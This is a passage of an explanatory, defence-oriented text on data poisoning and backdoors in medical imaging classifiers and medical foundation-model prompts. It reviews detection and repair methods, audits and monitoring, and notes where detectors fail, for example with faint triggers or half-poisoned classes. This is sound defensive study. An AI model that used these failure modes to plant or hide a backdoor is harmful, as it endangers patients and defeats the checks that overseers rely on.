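Explanation maps often highlight irrelevant areas even without an attack. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of films that *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, had classified correctly, and noted attention to visible artefacts in nine. If that rate held in everyday use, 1,000 films would produce about 90 such maps. An attacker who put the trigger on one film in 1,000 would add one more, so about 1% of these maps would come from the attack.

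On mammograms, Grad-CAM maps often miss the cancer even when the classifier has not been poisoned. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested unpoisoned classifiers on 1,345 views of breasts with cancer. The hottest point of the map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of views of non-dense breasts. A radiologist who treated every miss as a sign of poisoning would therefore wrongly suspect the classifier in about half of these views.

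A map in the right place can also mislead. Jaheen points out that it can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something else. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, concludes that nobody can assess an explanation by how clinically plausible it looks. A supplier who controls the training can also manipulate the maps directly. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers changed a model's weights to alter its maps while barely changing its answers.

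### When a map counts as evidence

When an explanation map highlights a corner of one film, that is a reason to inspect the corner. The evidence is much stronger if the maps highlight the same mark on several films with the same wrong answer. Someone can then cover the mark and run the films through the model again. If the running example's score goes from −5 back to +3, the model was relying on the square, regardless of what the map showed.

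That still wouldn't prove an attack, because networks can learn similar features from ordinary data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* lists surgical skin markings, chest drains and side markers as examples. The training labels may show whether someone tampered with the data. In Nikulins and colleagues' pen-mark experiment, anyone who pulled out the 335 marked photographs would have found 294 benign lesions labelled malignant, which is hard to explain as an accident.

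A clinician can learn much less from a normal-looking map. A clean model and a backdoored one usually produce similar maps on films without the trigger, so even a thousand normal maps from everyday use barely change the probability of a backdoor. When the model gives a suspicious answer, a normal map is evidence against a small, local trigger, provided the software generated the map for the answer the model actually gave. It can't rule out a diffuse trigger or poisoned labels.

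## Algorithms that search the data and the model for poisoning

Software can compare the representations of all the films in a training set at once and look for a group that differs from the rest, whereas a radiologist judges one film or explanation map at a time. Developers can also search a finished model for a backdoor, or try to train the backdoor out of it. Most of these methods work best against attacks that use a fixed patch with false labels, which is also the type of attack researchers have tested most.

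### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry (2018) showed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that poisoned images can stand out in a network's representations even when they don't in the raw pixels. Training amplifies the trigger inside the network because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label.

The developer first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, software collects the representations of all the images with that label and subtracts their average. It then finds the direction in which these centred representations vary most, and gives each image a score:

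sᵢ = (aᵢ · v)²

Here aᵢ is the centred representation of image i, and v is the direction of greatest variation, scaled to length 1. The dot product measures how far the image lies along that direction. Squaring it gives a high score to images far from the average on either side.

Suppose ten films are labeled "no pneumonia", but two of them are poisoned: they show pneumonia and have a white square in the corner. Suppose also that the model represents each film with two numbers, although a real model would use hundreds or thousands. The first number responds to the lungs, and is 4 on four of the clean films and 6 on the other four. It is also 4 on one poisoned film and 6 on the other. The second number responds to the square, and is 10 on the poisoned films and 0 on the clean ones.

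The averages are 5 and 2. After subtraction, the first number is −1 or +1 on every film, while the second is −2 on the clean films and +8 on the poisoned ones. The films vary far more in the second number, so v points along it. Each clean film scores (−2)² = 4, and each poisoned film scores 8² = 64.

The method compares each film with the class average, so it works only if the poisoned films are a minority. If five of the ten films had the square, the second number would average 5, and every film, poisoned or clean, would be 5 away from that average and score about 25.

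The scores also don't show whether an attack occurred. Every class has a highest-scoring tenth, and in a clean class that tenth is just the most unusual films.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) use the same kind of representations in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They argue that a poisoned network gives clean and poisoned films the same label for different reasons. It labels one film "no pneumonia" because the lungs look clear, and another because it has a square. The representations of films with the same label should therefore form two groups.

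Software first compresses each representation to a few numbers, because clustering is unreliable when each representation has very many. It then divides the class in two with k-means, which picks two centres, assigns each film to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its films, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In the ten-film example, k-means would separate the eight clean films from the two poisoned ones.

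However, k-means returns two groups whether or not the data contain poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. It would split the eight clean films alone into the four whose first number is 4 and the four whose first number is 6. Developers therefore need a rule for deciding which splits are suspicious. One option is to flag the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. That rule flags the two poisoned films out of ten and ignores the even split of the clean films. But it could also flag a small group of clean films, such as children's films or X-rays taken at the bedside.

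Another option is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the two groups are. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), this score did not distinguish clean sets of images from sets that also contained backdoor images, and many clean sets scored higher. But those backdoors arose in ordinary training and may be harder to separate than planted ones.

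Subtle triggers are a problem for any method that relies on clean and poisoned images forming separate groups. The 2021 overview notes that the images' representations don't separate well when the trigger is, for example, a single pixel on a CIFAR-10 photograph.

### Both methods on small chest X-rays

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Suresh Tamang tested the two methods separately and together on CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of chest X-rays reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. The trigger was a 3 × 3 square of maximum brightness near the bottom-right corner. In PneumoniaMNIST, Tamang added it to pneumonia X-rays and relabelled them as normal. He poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of each training set and repeated every setting five times.

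To combine the methods, he converted each spectral score to a rank between 0 and 1 within its class. He then averaged that rank with the clustering result, which was 1 for a flagged image and 0 for any other. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Images | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Combined AUROC |
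|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

With 1% of the training X-rays poisoned, about 47 of 4,708, the backdoor still worked almost every time. This attacker controlled only the data, so a backdoor can need far fewer X-rays than the tens of thousands that Nwadike and colleagues used. The tiny images and relatively large square may have made the backdoor easier to learn.

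On the X-rays, combining the methods always gave a higher AUROC than spectral signatures alone, but spectral signatures worked better than their AUROC suggests. At 10% poisoning, the "normal" class contained 1,685 images, of which 471 were poisoned. Even if spectral signatures had ranked all 471 above every clean image in that class, the AUROC would have been only about 0.90, because the most unusual images in the pneumonia class would have ranked equally high. The actual AUROC was 0.894, so spectral signatures ranked the images in the poisoned class almost perfectly, and clustering helped mainly by identifying which class to search.

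Tamang doesn't claim that the combination beats clustering alone. In one run at 5% poisoning, clustering found all 235 poisoned X-rays with no false alarms. A stricter rule, which also required an image to be in the top 10% of spectral scores for its class, found 145 because that top 10% contained only about 145 images.

Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. The ten classes had 5,000 photographs each, and the attack added 5,000 poisoned ones to a single class, so half of that class was poisoned. Clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs, probably because neither group was below the 35% limit. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but the formula suggests that clean and poisoned photographs got similar scores, because the average lies midway between the two groups when half the class is poisoned. A developer could have caught this attack by counting labels,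 because one class had doubled in size.

False alarms were less predictable. When the data contained no poisoning, clustering flagged none of the X-rays in any run. It flagged none of the CIFAR-10 photographs in three runs, but 3.5% and 3.0% of them in the other two. The five runs differed only in their random starting points, so a developer who ran the search once could have wrongly suspected more than 1,000 photographs.

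The near-perfect results on X-rays come from an easy test. If the images were scaled up to 224 × 224 pixels, the square would be 24 × 24 pixels and fully white, so a radiologist who looked at the corner would see it. Tamang didn't test faint or frequency triggers, or an attacker who tries to avoid these methods. He measured how many poisoned images the software found, but didn't remove the flagged images and retrain the network, so it is unknown whether the few it missed could still plant a backdoor.

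### Clean-label poisoning is harder to filter

When a poisoned image is correctly labelled, the model's representation of it may be the only sign of poisoning. One filter, deep k-nearest neighbours, removes an image if most of the images with the closest representations have a different label.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, tested the filter on CIFAR-10 attacks that could alter up to 500 training images. Against one attack it removed 431 poisoned images and 63 clean ones, but the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. Against another it removed only 31 poisoned images and 464 clean ones, yet that attack then succeeded only 3% of the time, with most of the poison still in the data. The share of poisoned images that a filter finds is therefore a poor guide to whether the resulting model is safe.

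### Working backwards to the trigger

A hospital that buys a finished classifier rarely receives the training images. If it gets the model's parameters, it can use trigger inversion, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for every image. Making a clean pneumonia classifier label every chest X-ray "no pneumonia" should require changing a large part of the lung area, whereas a small square in the corner may be enough if the classifier has a backdoor.

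The usual method looks for a mask m and a pattern p that make this total as small as possible:

(sum over clean images of L(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), t)) + λ × |m|

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where it is 0, the original image x is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The first term uses L, the same cross-entropy loss as in training, and is small when the model f gives the altered images the chosen label t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalizes large patterns, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

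Software repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. Suppose a classifier for nine types of tissue gives these sizes, in pixels: 12, 210, 225, 230, 240, 250, 255, 270 and 290. The median is 240, and the median distance from it is 15. Neural Cleanse, a well-known 2019 version of the method, multiplies this distance by 1.4826, which gives 22.2. It flags any class whose mask is more than twice that amount below the median. The mask of 12 pixels is 228 below the median, or about ten times 22.2, so that class is highly suspicious.

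This comparison doesn't work for a classifier with only two answers, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The median of two mask sizes is halfway between them, so both masks are equally far from it and get the same value, 1/1.4826 or 0.67, however much their sizes differ. A developer would need to compare the masks with those of other models known to be clean, and a hospital may not have any such models.

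Trigger inversion also assumes that a single pattern works on nearly every image. The method suits patches, but Abbasi and colleagues explain that such tools work poorly when the attack creates a different trigger for each image or comes from a compromised pretrained network. A faint change spread over the whole image may not produce a small mask either. If the attacker only flipped the labels of one patient group, there may be no added pattern to find.

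In *SoK*, a review of backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested Neural Cleanse and two related detectors on ten poisoned models in each setting. The detectors caught successful patch attacks on several network designs but missed successful attacks of one clean-label type. One detector could not process greyscale images without modification, which would be an obstacle in radiology.

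A small mask gives clinicians something to inspect, although, like an odd explanation map, it doesn't prove an attack. If the recovered pattern resembles a side marker, a radiologist may recognise it, and someone can then check the labels of the training films with that marker.

### Removing the poison before training

A developer can process every training image to try to destroy whatever an attacker added, without first looking for the poisoned ones. Hong and colleagues added random noise to each image and then used a diffusion model to remove it. The added noise obscures the attacker's faint changes, and the diffusion model is unlikely to restore them when it rebuilds the image.

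Stronger added noise (a higher σ) removes stronger changes but also more of the original detail. The resulting harm also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the classifier. This table shows three of their CIFAR-10 attacks, in which the attacker knew the classifier's design and could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels.

| Attack and training | Success rate: no denoising → σ = 0.1 → σ = 0.25 | Accuracy: no denoising → σ = 0.1 → σ = 0.25 |
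|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope, pretrained network | 100% → 0% → 0% | 93.5% → 93.3% → 92.7% |
| Witches' Brew, trained from scratch | 65% → 9% → 3% | 92.3% → 86.5% → 71.9% |
| Sleeper Agent (a backdoor), trained from scratch | 35% → 17% → 8% | 92.4% → 86.1% → 73.0% |

With a pretrained network, denoising stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained from scratch, even the weaker setting reduced accuracy by about six percentage points, or about 60 more errors in every 1,000 images. The paper's description of the loss as negligible is true only of the pretrained networks. In a version of the Sleeper Agent attack with a different limit on the pixel changes, denoising at σ = 0.1 coincided with a rise in the attack's success rate from 40.5% to 66.5%.

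The defence also comes with a mathematical guarantee. To get it, the developer trains many classifiers on separately noised and denoised copies of the data and lets them vote on each test image. If the vote is lopsided enough, no change below a certain size to the training images could have reversed it. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small classifiers this way in 1.7 days on one graphics processor, at 15 seconds each. Training on full-size X-rays would take far longer. The guarantee covers only attacks that leave the test image unaltered, so it doesn't apply to backdoors.

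None of these experiments used medical images. A denoiser can't distinguish an attacker's faint pattern from a faint sign of disease, so it might blur a hairline fracture or an early opacity. Radiologists would have to compare a sample of films before and after denoising to check for this. Denoising also does nothing about false labels and is unlikely to remove a solid white square.

### Retraining a poisoned model

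A developer can train an existing model further on images known to be clean. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested this on photographs of flowers and on CIFAR-10. They used 76% of each collection as the poisoned set and another 19% as the clean retraining set.

On the flower images, retraining lowered the success rate of a black-square trigger from 75% to 8% in one network and from 65% to 18% in another. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same or rose slightly. A classifier with less than 90% accuracy will put some flowers in the attacker's chosen class by mistake, so the remaining 8% may be mostly ordinary error, though the 18% probably isn't. Retraining was also less reliable against strong triggers that covered the whole image, but people could easily see many of those.

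A backdoor can remain even when its known trigger rarely works. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues found that other patterns could still activate a backdoor after a defence had made the original trigger useless. A hospital that discovers a white square is the trigger, retrains the classifier and tests it only with white squares could wrongly conclude that the classifier is safe. Training a new model from scratch on checked data avoids this problem, but it takes longer and the hospital must have enough checked data.

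Retraining on clean images could also fail to protect a harmed patient group, because it can correct only errors that those images contradict. If a hospital has 1,000 trusted films, 6% of them from patients under 20, and one in five of those shows pneumonia, then only about 12 films contradict a model that has been poisoned to miss pneumonia in young patients. The hospital would need to collect more films from that group, but it would know to do so only if it already suspected that the group was the target.

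### Repairing a poisoned prompt

If the attacker hid the backdoor in the prompt of a medical foundation model, the foundation model itself may be clean. Khan and colleagues, who tested such attacks in *BAPLe++*, also propose a repair called DePLe. It trains a new prompt on a small set of correctly labelled clean images while pushing it away from the suspect one. The quantity that training reduces is:

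Total = L − D

L is the ordinary loss on the clean images. D is the average squared distance between the numbers that the old and new prompts give for each diagnosis. Subtracting D favors a new prompt that differs from the old one, while L keeps it useful for diagnosis.

Khan and colleagues tested DePLe on the same 12 combinations of models and datasets as their attack:

| Model | Dataset | Attack success, before → after repair | Clean accuracy, before → after repair |
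|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID | 99.6% → 5.1% | 81.3% → 83.3% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 | 99.5% → 33.4% | 61.0% → 68.0% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC | 99.1% → 19.2% | 47.2% → 50.5% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID | 100% → 54.4% | 84.1% → 83.4% |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 | 99.9% → 30.8% | 63.6% → 57.7% |
| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC | 99.6% → 42.5% | 36.8% → 35.9% |
| PLIP | Kather | 98.2% → 21.2% | 87.8% → 94.3% |
| PLIP | PanNuke | 96.4% → 46.6% | 83.4% → 83.7% |
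| PLIP | DigestPath | 96.8% → 36.9% | 90.2% → 90.7% |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 95.5% → 66.6% | 89.3% → 96.2% |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 90.5% → 51.6% | 81.0% → 86.9% |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 82.0% → 66.4% | 90.3% → 90.5% |

The repair reduced the attack's success in every case, but brought it below 10% only once. In four of the 12 cases, the trigger still worked more than half the time. Where the model is inaccurate anyway, as BioMedCLIP is on MIMIC, some of the remaining "successes" are probably ordinary errors. Ordinary errors can't explain the result for QuiltNet on bowel tissue. The repaired model was right on 96.2% of clean images, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would think this repair was the most successful, but the model still gave the attacker's answer on 66.6% of triggered images.

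The researchers also tried blurring, compressing or otherwise changing the images at test time instead of changing the prompt. These methods need no clean training images, but their results were erratic. Heavy JPEG compression did better than DePLe against the trigger in the same bowel tissue case (45.3%) but cut accuracy to 77.5%.

A hospital with clean labelled images could also discard the suspect prompt and train a new one normally. Khan and colleagues report that the gain in accuracy on clean images disappears when the new prompt isn't pushed away from the old one, but this doesn't show whether an ordinary new prompt would have resisted the trigger just as well. They leave the question of attackers who adapt to the repair to future work.

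Their attack also poses a problem for clustering. The representations of triggered images did not form a single separate group, perhaps because the backdoor depends partly on the prompt. The researchers suggest that methods that examine only image representations may therefore miss such backdoors.

### How far to trust reported success

The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues covers 183 papers on backdoor defences published at leading conferences since 2018. More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet. Most of the attacks used in the tests relied on visible patches and false labels, and the five most common dated from 2021 or earlier. Only 58% of the papers addressed attackers who know about the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

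The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, and no defence did well across all three image collections. Many did well on digits but failed on harder images. On ImageNet, only Metasift removed the backdoor and kept the classifier useful, with an average accuracy of about 71%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, it left accuracy at roughly 12%.

Spectral signatures did badly on CIFAR-100. The trigger still worked 41% of the time on average at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 95% of the time at 20%. This is probably partly because each class has only 500 training photographs, so 250 false ones added to a single class make up a third of it, and 500 make up half. In a pneumonia classifier with thousands of films in each class, the same number of poisoned films would be a small minority, which suits the method. The review's results may therefore understate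 how well spectral signatures would work in hospitals.

Its findings on clean models may matter more to a hospital, because most classifiers presumably aren't poisoned. When there was no attack, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranged from 4% to 82%, depending on the defence applied. Many of the papers never discuss this loss of accuracy. A hospital that ran an unsuitable defence as a precaution could do more harm than an attack would.

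Attack success rates also varied widely across ten repeats of the same experiment for more than half of the defences tested this way, so one good result may be luck. The reviewers did not use medical images. They ran each defence with its default settings and acknowledge that careful tuning would probably have improved some results.

Tamang's study meets some of these standards by repeating each run, including clean data and reporting its failures prominently. But the only trigger it tests is a patch of the oldest kind. The DePLe experiments used medical images and a stronger attack, and their results were much less impressive.

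### What each method needs, and who could run it

| Method | What it needs | What it may miss | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Training images, labels and the trained network | Faint triggers, prompt backdoors, classes where about half the images are poisoned | The developer, or a hospital that trained its own model |
| Trigger inversion | The model's parameters and some clean images | Triggers that are diffuse or differ between images, false labels without a trigger | The developer, or an auditor with access to the model |
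| Diffusion denoising | Training images and a diffusion model | False labels, solid patches | The developer, before training |
| Retraining on clean images | The model's parameters and trusted labelled images | Strong full-image triggers, harm to groups with few trusted images | The developer, or a hospital with its own AI team |
| Prompt repair (DePLe) | The foundation model, the suspect prompt and trusted labelled images | Backdoors in the foundation model itself | A hospital AI team that adapts foundation models |

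A hospital that uses a classifier over the internet, or buys one as a sealed product, can't run any of these methods and can only ask the developer to run them and share the results. A hospital with its own model could use Tamang's software, which is free and works from the command line. He ran all 40 experiments on his own computer, but the images were tiny, and even CIFAR-10 caused a memory error he had to fix. In the review, some runs on ImageNet took more than 24 hours or needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Tamang also notes that nobody has tested whether hospital security teams can use his software's reports.

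None of these methods is well suited to detecting label poisoning without a trigger. For that, a hospital still depends mainly on expert relabelling, perhaps helped by software that analyses a model's explanations.

Radiologists and pathologists can help without running the software, by labeling the trusted images that several of the methods need and judging what the software flags. Suppose clustering flags all 80 poisoned films in the training set of 8,000, along with 3% of the clean ones, as in its worse runs on CIFAR-10. About 318 films would be flagged, a quarter of them poisoned. A radiologist could read them in five or six hours and would find dozens that have the same white square and show obvious pneumonia but are labeled "no pneumonia".

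## Testing and monitoring that clinical models need

A hospital that can't search a classifier's training data or parameters for poisoning can still test its outputs. The result depends on the images and labels used in the test, and the developer's test set may be as corrupt as the training set.

### How a poisoned model passes its own test

If an attacker changes labels before the developers split off the test set, that set contains false labels too. Suppose an attacker has changed 75% of the women's pneumonia labels to "no pneumonia", and the test set includes 100 films of women who really have pneumonia. Only 25 of those films still have the right label. The table compares a good model, which flags 90 of the 100, with a poisoned model, which flags none.

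| Model | Pneumonias it catches | Answers that match the test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 of 100 | About 30 of 100 |
| Poisoned | 0 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

The good model flags about 68 of the 75 mislabelled films, and the scoring software counts each flag as a false alarm. A developer who relied on the scores for these films would choose the poisoned model.

Testing a model on films without the trigger doesn't reveal a backdoor. Any triggered films in the test set have the attacker's label, so the software counts the model's wrong answers on them as correct.

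### Films and labels the attacker never touched

To build a trusted test set, a hospital needs films from a source that didn't supply the training data, or from scanner files that nobody could have altered since. Two radiologists label each film without seeing the old label or the classifier's answer, and a CT scan or laboratory result settles the doubtful cases. Someone outside the training team keeps the files. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, similarly recommends hiding the test data from the developers and the device's outputs from the people who decide the reference diagnoses. The FDA's stated concern is bias and opportunistic tweaking, but the same separation also makes tampering harder for a dishonest insider.

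External validation means testing the model on films from other hospitals. It can expose errors that the model learned from one hospital's false labels, because the other hospitals' labels don't share them. According to MedTech Dive, the head of the FDA's device centre, Michelle Tarver, said in April 2026 that AI should be validated in the population it is meant for. That matters because outside films can't reveal harm to patients they don't include. When Kulkarni and colleagues poisoned labels for patients aged 0–20, their two outside collections contained no children. Public collections also contain many wrong labels, and a model may do worse at another hospital just because the scanners differ.

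Subgroup results are the main way to expose label poisoning aimed at one kind of patient. The FDA's draft guidance recommends reporting performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and imaging equipment. Results by hospital and equipment could reveal a backdoor that only one scanner's images activate. But unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group, the draft guidance calls only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in it. A manufacturer could follow that advice and still test too few diseased patients in the group to detect a large drop in sensitivity.

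To look for triggers, a tester takes films that the model classifies correctly, adds a mark or changes the contrast, and counts how many answers change. Radiologists can suggest marks that occur on real films, such as side markers, stray letters and black borders. If a white square in the corner changes the model's answer to "no pneumonia" on 85 of 100 pneumonia films, the tester has found a serious fault, whether or not someone planted it. The tester can also cover the corners of films that the model got wrong and run them again to see whether the answers change.

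Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A 3 × 3 square of black and white pixels can have 512 patterns and fit in 49,284 positions on a 224 × 224 pixel image, which makes about 25 million triggers of this kind alone. Triggers can also be made from noise, warping or frequency changes. Many backdoors tolerate small differences in the trigger, which makes the search easier, but a test that finds no backdoor rules out only triggers similar to those tried.

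| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall results on trusted films | A general loss of accuracy | Harm to a small group, backdoors |
| External validation | Errors learned from one source's labels or equipment | Harm to groups absent from the outside films, backdoors |
| Subgroup results on trusted films | False labels aimed at a recorded group | Harm to groups that nobody recorded or that are too small, most backdoors |
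| Altered inputs | Backdoors with a trigger like one of those tried | Other triggers, false labels without a trigger |

A clean-label attack on one patient's film would pass all four, unless that film happened to be in the test.

### How many patients an audit takes

Return to the classifier whose sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70 in one group of patients. To tell those two figures apart with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, an auditor needs this many diseased patients from the group:

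n = (1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30))² / (0.90 − 0.70)² ≈ 24

The group makes up 5% of patients, and 10% of the group have pneumonia, so 1,000 patients include five such cases. The auditor therefore has to wait for about 4,800 patients. The formula slightly underestimates the requirement for numbers this small, and an exact calculation gives 29 cases, or 5,800 patients. A department that sees 20,000 patients a year would need three to four months.

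If the auditor already suspects the right group, a radiologist who takes a minute per film could check it in four hours, because only about 240 of the 4,800 patients belong to it. But the auditor usually doesn't know which group to suspect. With 20 groups of this size, testing each one at the 5% level would raise about one false alarm even if the model were clean. Dividing the 5% by 20 corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 42 cases per group, or 8,400 patients in total, whose films would take 140 hours to read.

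A trusted test set can avoid the wait, since it doesn't have to contain disease at its natural rate. A hospital could pick 42 films of confirmed pneumonia from each of the 20 groups in its archive, 840 in all, and two radiologists could label them in a combined 28 hours. The set would also need healthy films to check for false alarms. The hard part is finding 42 confirmed cases in the smaller groups.

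This kind of audit misses backdoors with rare triggers. Suppose one film in 1,000 carries the trigger and the backdoor makes the model miss 85% of the pneumonias on those films. Sensitivity across all patients falls from 90% to 89.925%. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 1.26 million pneumonias to detect the drop. That would take 12.6 million patients, or more than 600 years of the department's work, and only about two of its 2,000 pneumonias a year would carry the trigger. An auditor who knew the trigger could find the backdoor in an afternoon by adding it to 100 films. Tests with altered inputs are therefore worth doing even though they cover so little.

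### Counting misses after deployment

A model that passed a good test can still fail later because the developer updated it, the scanners changed, or the test was too small. The FDA notes that users may be less likely to notice a change in a device's performance when it is part of a highly automated process, or when a different professional sees the patient afterward.

Monitoring starts with finding out which patients were ill. A hospital can link the classifier's answers to later CT scans, laboratory results and readmissions, but these records cover only patients who came back because their illness got worse or their doctor had doubts. A radiologist can reread a random sample of the films that the classifier cleared to look for missed illness in the other patients.

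The department can then plot each group's misses on a control chart, with a line at the expected number and a limit three standard deviations above it. Here the targeted group has about 25 pneumonias a quarter. A clean model would miss 2.5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 1.5, so the limit is 7. The poisoned model would miss 7.5 on average. Its misses would have about a 49% chance of exceeding the limit in any one quarter, so the alarm would take about two quarters on average. A clean model's misses would exceed the limit about 0.2% of the time, or one false alarm every five or six years across 20 groups.

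A running total can raise the alarm sooner. The department adds 1.10 for each pneumonia the classifier misses and subtracts 0.25 for each one it catches, never letting the total fall below zero. (These changes are the natural logarithms of 0.30/0.10 and 0.70/0.90, and they measure how strongly each result favours the poisoned rate over the clean one.) With the poisoned model, the total rises by 0.15 per case on average. If the alarm is set at 6, it would go off after roughly 35 cases, or a little over four months, but there would be somewhat more false alarms than with the quarterly chart.

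The expected miss rate on both charts has to come from a trusted test or from comparable patients in other groups. If poisoning before delivery has already lowered the model's sensitivity to 0.70, a department that uses its first six months as the baseline will accept that sensitivity as normal.

They also assume that the department learns nearly every true diagnosis. If it learns about only half of the pneumonias, the wait roughly doubles. If the pneumonias that were missed are the ones the department never learns about, the chart will show no sign of them.

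### Asking a second model

A second classifier, trained on different data by different people, can flag films worth rereading before anyone knows the diagnosis. Suppose it also has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the two models make errors independently. Among the department's 20,000 patients in a year, the poisoned classifier clears about 16,400 films, including 220 with pneumonia. The second model flags about 1,800 of the cleared films, including 198 of the 220 with pneumonia. A radiologist could read those 1,800 films in about 30 hours, compared with more than 270 hours for everything the classifier cleared.

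Counting disagreements alone works badly, because the share of the targeted group's films that the first model clears and the second flags would rise only from 9% to 10.8%. Detecting that rise takes about 2,100 of the group's films, or two years' worth, so somebody has to read the films on which the models disagree.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the two models make independent errors. Real models tend to miss the same faint pneumonias, so a second model would catch fewer of the first model's ordinary misses than calculated. It would also miss the cases that poisoning caused the first to miss if both developers had started from the same poisoned foundation model or trained on the same poisoned public dataset. A hospital therefore has to ask both suppliers where their data and pretrained networks came from.

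Abtahi and colleagues propose a broader version called MEDLEY, in which a hospital runs models from several vendors alongside older versions of its own models. The hospital records how often the models normally disagree, then looks for a sudden rise in disagreement within one group of patients. If a model was poisoned before delivery, this baseline already includes the effects of the poisoning. Comparing models from several vendors helps with this problem, but comparing successive versions of one model exposes only poisoning introduced by an update. Abtahi and colleagues state that MEDLEY still needs validation and that nobody has yet measured its computing requirements, false alarms or burden on staff.

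### Updates, incidents and rollback

Developers often retrain a classifier on new films, and every retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its AI software and gets them authorised together. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers that such a plan can bring improvements to market materially faster, provided they implement the changes exactly as planned. These plans will probably also mean more frequent updates for hospitals.

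A hospital can run every new version on its trusted test set before switching over. Because both versions classify the same films, the tester can examine the films on which their answers differ. If the new version misses 20 pneumonias that the old one caught, all in young patients, the problem is clear without a sample-size calculation. The hospital should keep the films away from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the model to pass. The FDA also wants manufacturers to document any difference between the version they tested and the version they release.

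When a chart or a clinician's report suggests a problem, the hospital can go back to the previous version of the classifier, provided it kept a copy. This removes poison that came with the last update but not poison that was there from the start, so the older version also has to pass the test on the affected group. If it fails, the hospital should stop using the classifier for those patients, or altogether. Before retraining the model, staff should save the current version, its logs and the list of training files, because retraining may overwrite the evidence.

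### Drift or sabotage

Performance can also fall without an attack. A hospital buys a new scanner, or begins to see older patients, and the films no longer resemble the ones the model learned from. This is drift. A few comparisons separate it from a fault in the model:

- If the model gives the same answers as before on stored trusted films but does worse on new patients, the films or the patients have changed. The likely cause is drift.
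- If a new version fails on stored films that the old version got right, the update caused the fault. The cause could be poisoned data, accidental label errors or a programming mistake.
- If the model has always failed on one group in the trusted set, the fault dates from its original training, or from a pretrained network underneath it.

These comparisons locate the fault but don't show whether it was deliberate. The FDA lists performance drift among the things an attacker might cause, by shifting the input data slightly over time. But a model may fail on children's films simply because the developer had few of them. To tell sabotage from accident, investigators have to examine the training data and find out who changed what.

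### Records of where images and labels came from

Investigators can check whether images were altered only if somebody kept records of the originals. One useful record is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit number. If one pixel changes by a single grey level, the new code bears no resemblance to the old one. A hospital can compute each image's hash when the scanner produces it and store the code where the people who handle the images can't edit it. Before training, software computes the codes again and lists every file that no longer matches.

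Ordinary processing also changes an image's hash. When a developer shrinks an image to 224 × 224 pixels, the smaller copy needs its own hash and a record of the software that made it. Otherwise an attacker can alter the copy, and checking the original's hash won't reveal the change. The FDA suggests hashes as one way for manufacturers to guard against poisoning, along with authenticating the data, cleansing it and searching it for anomalies.

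An attacker who can edit both the image and its stored hash can make them match again, and a digital signature prevents this. The scanner computes the hash and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key can make a new one. A generated image would have no valid signature from a hospital scanner, however realistic it looked.

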